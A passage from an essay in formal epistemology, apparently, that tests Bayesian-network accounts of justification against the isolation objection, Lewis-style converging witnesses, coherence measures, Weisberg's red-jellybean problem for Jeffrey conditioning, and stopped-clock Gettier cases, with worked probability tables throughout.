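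The regress of reasons remains even with a network, however. The visitor started with a credence of 0.99 that the tower clock worked, and someone can ask what justified that credence. He could add a node for how often the town repairs its clocks, but that node would need a starting probability too. Pearl treats such a probability as a summary of background knowledge that nobody has spelled out. The resulting view is closer to foundationalism with weakly supported basic beliefs than to BonJour's coherentism, because starting credences and new observations come from outside the calculation.

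Still, later evidence can change the starting credences, so they are not a foundation in Descartes's sense. When an independent shop clock agrees with the tower clock, the visitor's credence that the tower clock works rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. He relied on the tower clock to form a belief about the time, and other evidence about the time now helps him judge the clock. But the network doesn't settle which starting credences are reasonable.

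## Is network justification enough for knowledge?

On the network reading of "justified", the visitor who sees the tower clock read noon is justified in believing that it is noon, because his credences as a whole make it 0.991 likely. If it is noon, JTB implies that he knows it. Lottery cases are already a problem for any definition that treats justification as high probability. Even without them, a defender of the network reading has to explain why opinions that fit together are any more likely to be true.

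### Networks that have lost touch with the world

Someone who believed every word of a long, consistent novel would have beliefs that fit together well but were mostly false. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among a person's beliefs, so it is unclear how it could connect those beliefs to anything else. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), if only relations among beliefs matter, coherence could warrant a belief that has nothing to do with what the person sees and hears. A related objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it.

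Coherentists usually reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour gave this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics often classify such theories as weak foundationalism, on which coherence can only strengthen beliefs that already have some support. A Bayesian can accept that label, because the visitor has to look at the clock to find out the time and can't do so by rearranging his opinions.

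What he learns by looking still depends on his initial credences. Suppose a second visitor, for no particular reason, has credence 0.99 that the tower clock stopped at noon years ago and credence 0.01 that it works. He trusts the shop clock as much as the first visitor does.

| What both have seen | First visitor's credence in noon | Second visitor's credence in noon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
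| The tower clock reads noon | 0.991 | 0.101 |
| An independent shop clock also reads noon | 0.99999 | 0.991 |

Both men follow the laws of probability at every step. Their opinions converge in the last row only because they agree about the shop clock. A third visitor who was nearly sure that the town keeps all its clocks stopped at noon for the tourists would learn almost nothing from either clock. So observations answer the isolation objection, but people with strange starting credences can respond to the same observations very differently.

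### When agreement points to the truth

C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to agree unless they were telling the truth.

Suppose the police have ten equally likely suspects for a theft, one of whom is John. Each witness either saw the thief and names him, or saw nothing and names a suspect at random. Whether one witness saw the thief doesn't affect the chance that another did.

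| Witnesses who name John | Probability that John did it, if no witness saw the thief | Probability that John did it, if each had a 0.2 chance of seeing the thief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Four weak witnesses together make a strong case, as Lewis thought. But if the second only repeats what the first told him, the probability that John is guilty stays at 0.28. And if none of them saw anything, their agreement is no evidence of his guilt. BonJour disagreed with Lewis, claiming that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show they were telling the truth even if no single report had any credibility. Michael Huemer argued against this claim in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof against it in 2002. If each report is equally likely whether or not John is guilty, and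 the reports are independent of each other given the facts, each one multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Huemer later decided that this had not refuted coherentism. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a condition under which two sources that lack credibility individually can still support what they agree on. Suppose, for example, there is a 0.1 chance that the two witnesses are honest onlookers who saw the thief, and a 0.9 chance that they are the thief's friends, each of whom names an innocent suspect at random. One report that names John then has probability 0.1 if he is guilty, because only onlookers would name him. It also has probability 0.1 if he is innocent, because each of the thief's friends has nine innocent people to choose from. So one report doesn't change the probability that John is guilty. But two reports that name him have probability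 0.1 if he is guilty and only about 0.011 if he isn't, so they raise the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

This is an exception to the simple rule, but it doesn't give BonJour justification from coherence alone. The agreement matters because the police already gave some credence to the witnesses' honesty. If the police had been sure the witnesses were the thief's friends, either report would have cleared John. *Coherentism, reliability and Bayesian networks* likewise concluded that the value of coherence depends on what is doubtful about the sources, for example whether we know they are no better than chance or don't know how reliable they are. A person therefore can't establish that her senses are reliable just by noticing that they agree, because she needs some credence in their reliability to begin with.

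### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

Even when witnesses are independent and fairly reliable, a more coherent story need not be more probable. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. David Glass and Olsson separately proposed a measure of overlap, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

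Suppose two witnesses both name John, and compare a case with ten suspects to a case with only two.

| Chance that each witness saw the thief | Probability that John did it, ten suspects | Probability that John did it, two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

With poor witnesses, John is more likely to be guilty in the case with two suspects, mainly because he was more likely to be guilty before they testified. With better witnesses, he is more likely to be guilty in the case with ten, because they would rarely have agreed on him by chance. But a measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, not on how good the witnesses are, so it must rank the two cases the same way in both rows. Shogenji's measure is 10 for ten suspects and 2 for two, which is the wrong order for poor witnesses. The overlap measure is 1 in both cases, so it ranks neither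 above the other.

Olsson proved in 2005 that every measure fails in one of these two ways. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had published a similar result in 2003, using pairs of stories that were equally probable before anyone reported them. Which story was more probable afterwards depended on how reliable the witnesses were.

These results are less damaging to the network reading than to BonJour's theory. The police could work out every figure in the table from the starting probabilities and the reliability of the witnesses, which a network already includes, without measuring coherence. Shogenji makes a similar point in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* with a simple model in which the hypothesis's prior probability and its relation to each piece of evidence settle how probable it becomes, so coherence makes no further difference.

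But people often don't know how reliable their sources are, and coherence might then be a useful clue. Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence raises the probability of truth to some extent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the increase may be small. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure of coherence that divides the overlap between claims by the overlap they would have if they were independent. They motivate it with two reports, that Mr A went to a party and that Ms B did. In one version, both are likely to go but she tends to avoid him. In the other, both are unlikely to go but she enjoys his company.

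| Measure | She avoids him | She enjoys his company |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Shogenji's measure | 0.95 | 3.57 |
| Hartmann and Trpin's measure | 0.93 | 4.25 |

The reports fit together better when she enjoys his company, but the overlap measure gives the opposite result because it gives probable claims higher scores.

Hartmann and Trpin then tested how well their measure and three versions of the overlap measure could distinguish sets of true claims from sets that contained a falsehood. The sets were randomly generated and had two to seven claims each. All four measures did better than chance, though far from perfectly, and for larger sets the new measure was among the best. But Hartmann and Trpin had deliberately paired every claim with a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, because fairy tales are coherent too. So their results show that coherence can help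 people whose beliefs are already in touch with the facts, whereas the isolation objection is that coherent beliefs may not be.

Trpin and Justin looked at one practical use of coherence, rejecting evidence that fits badly with what one already believes. Physicists were right to do this with the faster-than-light neutrinos. But researchers who measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan's experiment of 1913 went wrong by doing the same. Millikan had used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air, and for decades scientists played down more accurate results because those results disagreed with his.

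In Trpin and Justin's 2025 simulation, inquirers tried to learn the probabilities in a small network connecting clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. They received 50 batches of 100 observations. Some accepted every batch, while others rejected any batch that would make their picture of the most likely situation less coherent. When 30 per cent of the observed values were randomly wrong and the inquirers' starting credences were nearly right, those who rejected incoherent batches ended up much closer to the truth, by 0.59 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. With 5 per cent of the values wrong, their advantage was only 0.02, and it became a disadvantage of 0.08 when the starting credences were poor. When some of the evidence came from a biased source, rejecting incoherent batches almost never helped and sometimes led inquirers away from the truth.

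So an inquirer should use coherence as a filter only if she has good reason to trust her present beliefs and to think that errors in the evidence are frequent and random. Trpin and Justin also gave every inquirer correct information about which events depend on which, so their simulation can't show how well coherence serves someone who is wrong about those dependencies.

### The red jellybean

The reply to the isolation objection relied on experience to connect a network with the world. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that Bayesians can't easily explain how experience makes this connection. For example, a woman sees what looks like a red jellybean and becomes confident that it is red. If she then notices that the lights have a red tint, her confidence should fall back to where it started, because a bean of another colour could also look red in that light.

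Suppose that before she looks, she has credence 0.1 that the bean is red and 0.01 that the lighting is red, and she treats the two as unrelated. Looking raises her credence that the bean is red to 0.9. The table compares two ways a Bayesian could describe this change.

| Possibility | Before looking | After looking, using Jeffrey's rule on the bean's colour | After conditionalizing on "it looks red" |
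|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red light | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Red bean, ordinary light | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| Other bean, red light | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| Other bean, ordinary light | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.016 |

Jeffrey's rule keeps the odds of ordinary light at 99 to 1, both among the possibilities with a red bean and among those without one. When she learns that the light is red, only the first and third rows remain, and her credence that the bean is red is still 0.009 / 0.010 = 0.9. Weisberg proves that whenever the lighting has no bearing on the bean's colour before she looks, and she applies Jeffrey's rule to the colour, the lighting has no bearing on it afterwards either.

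Suppose instead that she notices the lights first. She should learn almost nothing from the bean's appearance, and her credence should stay at 0.1. She has had the same two experiences, but she ends up at 0.1 rather than 0.9 because they came in a different order. The mathematician Carl Wagner proved that, under fairly weak conditions, if the order must not matter, each experience must multiply her odds by the same number whichever comes first. When she saw the bean first, its appearance raised her odds from 1:9 to 9:1, multiplying them by 81. It would have to multiply them by 81 even when she already knew that the light was red, which would be absurd. So Bayesians who use Jeffrey's rule in this way must either let the order of experiences matter when it shouldn't or give up Quine's idea that what we learn from an experience depends on our other beliefs.

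The natural repair is to add "it looks red" to the network, with arrows leading to it from the bean's colour and from the lighting. Suppose the bean is sure to look red if either it or the light is red, and otherwise has a 0.002 chance of looking red. The last column of the table shows her credences after she conditionalizes on its looking red. Her credence that the bean is red is again about 0.9, but she now gives more credence than before to the possibility that the light is red and the bean is another colour. If she then learns that the light is red, her credence that the bean is red falls to 0.009 / 0.090 = 0.1, as it should.

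The drawback is that "it looks red" now has probability 1. This breaks Cromwell's rule, because it isn't a logical truth that the bean looks red to her. People can be unsure even of how things look to them, for example when they can't decide whether a pale bean looks pink or orange, though some philosophers would accept certainty about how things look.

She could give "it looks red" a credence of 0.95 and apply Jeffrey's rule to that. But suppose a neurology laboratory then tells her that she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. This should remove her reason for thinking that the bean looks red, but Jeffrey's rule prevents that, as it did with the lighting. She could add another node for how her experience seems to her, but the same problem would arise there. At some point she must either be certain of something or hold an uncertain opinion whose support no later discovery can undercut.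 Weisberg calls the second option "foundationalism with uncertain foundations".

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong list of possibilities. Looking at the bean should change the woman's opinion about how its colour is related to the lighting, so a list that distinguishes only colours is too coarse. If her look at the bean directly sets her credences in the table's four combinations to the values in the last column, the news about the light then affects her opinion about the colour as it should, and she needn't be certain of how the bean looks. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives another reason to be flexible about the list. Someone who already knows that a tablecloth is green but is unsure about the lighting may learn only about the lighting by looking at the tablecloth.

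Weisberg anticipated this kind of reply. With a fine enough list, Jeffrey's rule allows any change of opinion, so the result depends entirely on which new credences are chosen. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on one's theories. Wagner's reply shows that a Bayesian can avoid both certainty and Weisberg's dilemma. But as with the cloth in the dim hallway, the rule doesn't determine which new credences a glance justifies. Without some other standard, we couldn't criticize the person in Weisberg's example who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism.

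### A true belief from a stopped clock

Even with a satisfactory account of starting credences and experience, a visitor who looked at the clock at noon would reach the same 0.991 whether the clock was working or had stopped years ago. His belief would be true in both cases, so on the network reading he would have knowledge in both. Zagzebski's recipe will produce cases like this as long as a justified belief can be false.

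We could require that the links in a person's network match real dependencies in the world. This could mean that the probabilities in the network are about right in general. But the visitor's probabilities already meet that requirement, since he allowed a 0.01 chance that the clock had stopped, and perhaps one town clock in a hundred has. The requirement would instead exclude Henry, who is looking at a real barn but is badly wrong about how many barn-like things in the area are barns.

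It could also mean that the dependence a person relies on holds on this occasion. The clock must read noon *because* it is noon. This rules out knowledge for the visitor with the stopped clock, and for Mary, whose experience depended on her brother-in-law and not on her husband. Henry can still know, since a real barn causes his experience in the normal way. These verdicts are good, but Zagzebski's dilemma applies here too. If the clock reads noon because it is noon, then it is noon, so the truth condition is redundant. If the dependence need only hold usually, a belief can again be true by luck.

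A match with the world isn't enough for knowledge either. In 2021, Alex Flint published a series of posts on LessWrong about whether knowledge could be a correspondence between a map and the territory it represents. Flint wanted to be able to tell what a machine knows by examining its internals, for example whether a robot vacuum cleaner has learned human psychology. In the comments on *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Rohin Shah summarizes four definitions that Flint tried and rejected.

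| Proposed sign that something is gaining knowledge | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| It comes to resemble its surroundings | A computer can store a map as ones and zeros that look nothing like the place |
| It comes to carry more information about its surroundings | Light that falls on a rock leaves traces of what is around it |
| Its digital records come to carry more information | A video camera that never stops recording would gain more knowledge than a person |
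| Its actions become better suited to its surroundings | A ship's crew could map a coast and sink before anyone used the map |

A defender of JTB can say that the rock and the camera know nothing because they have no beliefs. The crew have beliefs about the coast, so they can know where it lies even if they never act on that knowledge. But Flint's examples do count against replacing belief and justification with a match between a network and the world, since such matches are extremely common.

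One of the commenters, Chloe Thompson, raises a case much like the stopped clock, in which someone draws a dot on a map at random and it happens to mark an object's position. Under Thompson's proposed measure of knowledge, the map would contain knowledge of where the object is. Thompson suggests that anyone who wants to exclude such coincidences could average the measure over the different positions that the dot and the object might have had. This would exclude a dot drawn at random, but not a stopped clock in a town where nearly all the clocks work, because the average would still be high. To exclude the clock, we have to ask what made it read noon on this occasion.

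We also have to decide how much of a network must match. Egré and colleagues end their paper with a puzzle about people who have several reasons for a belief, only some of them adequate. Suppose the visitor has seen both clocks, and only the tower clock has stopped. The shop clock alone would give him credence 0.991 that it is noon. If belief requires 0.99, he would still believe it is noon without the tower clock, so it seems reasonable to say he knows. If belief requires 0.995, he needs both clocks to believe it, and the tower clock gives him no information about the time.

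Egré and colleagues would allow us to count a match with the world as part of justification. They hope that someone can define an adequate reason without mentioning knowledge, perhaps in terms of what makes a claim true. "The clock reads noon because it is noon" gives such a definition for one case, so the requirement needn't be circular. But if we say that the visitor is justified only when the clock works, he can lose his justification through bad luck alone, as on Williamson's account. It is clearer to say that he is equally justified whether or not the clock works, and that knowledge also requires the match.
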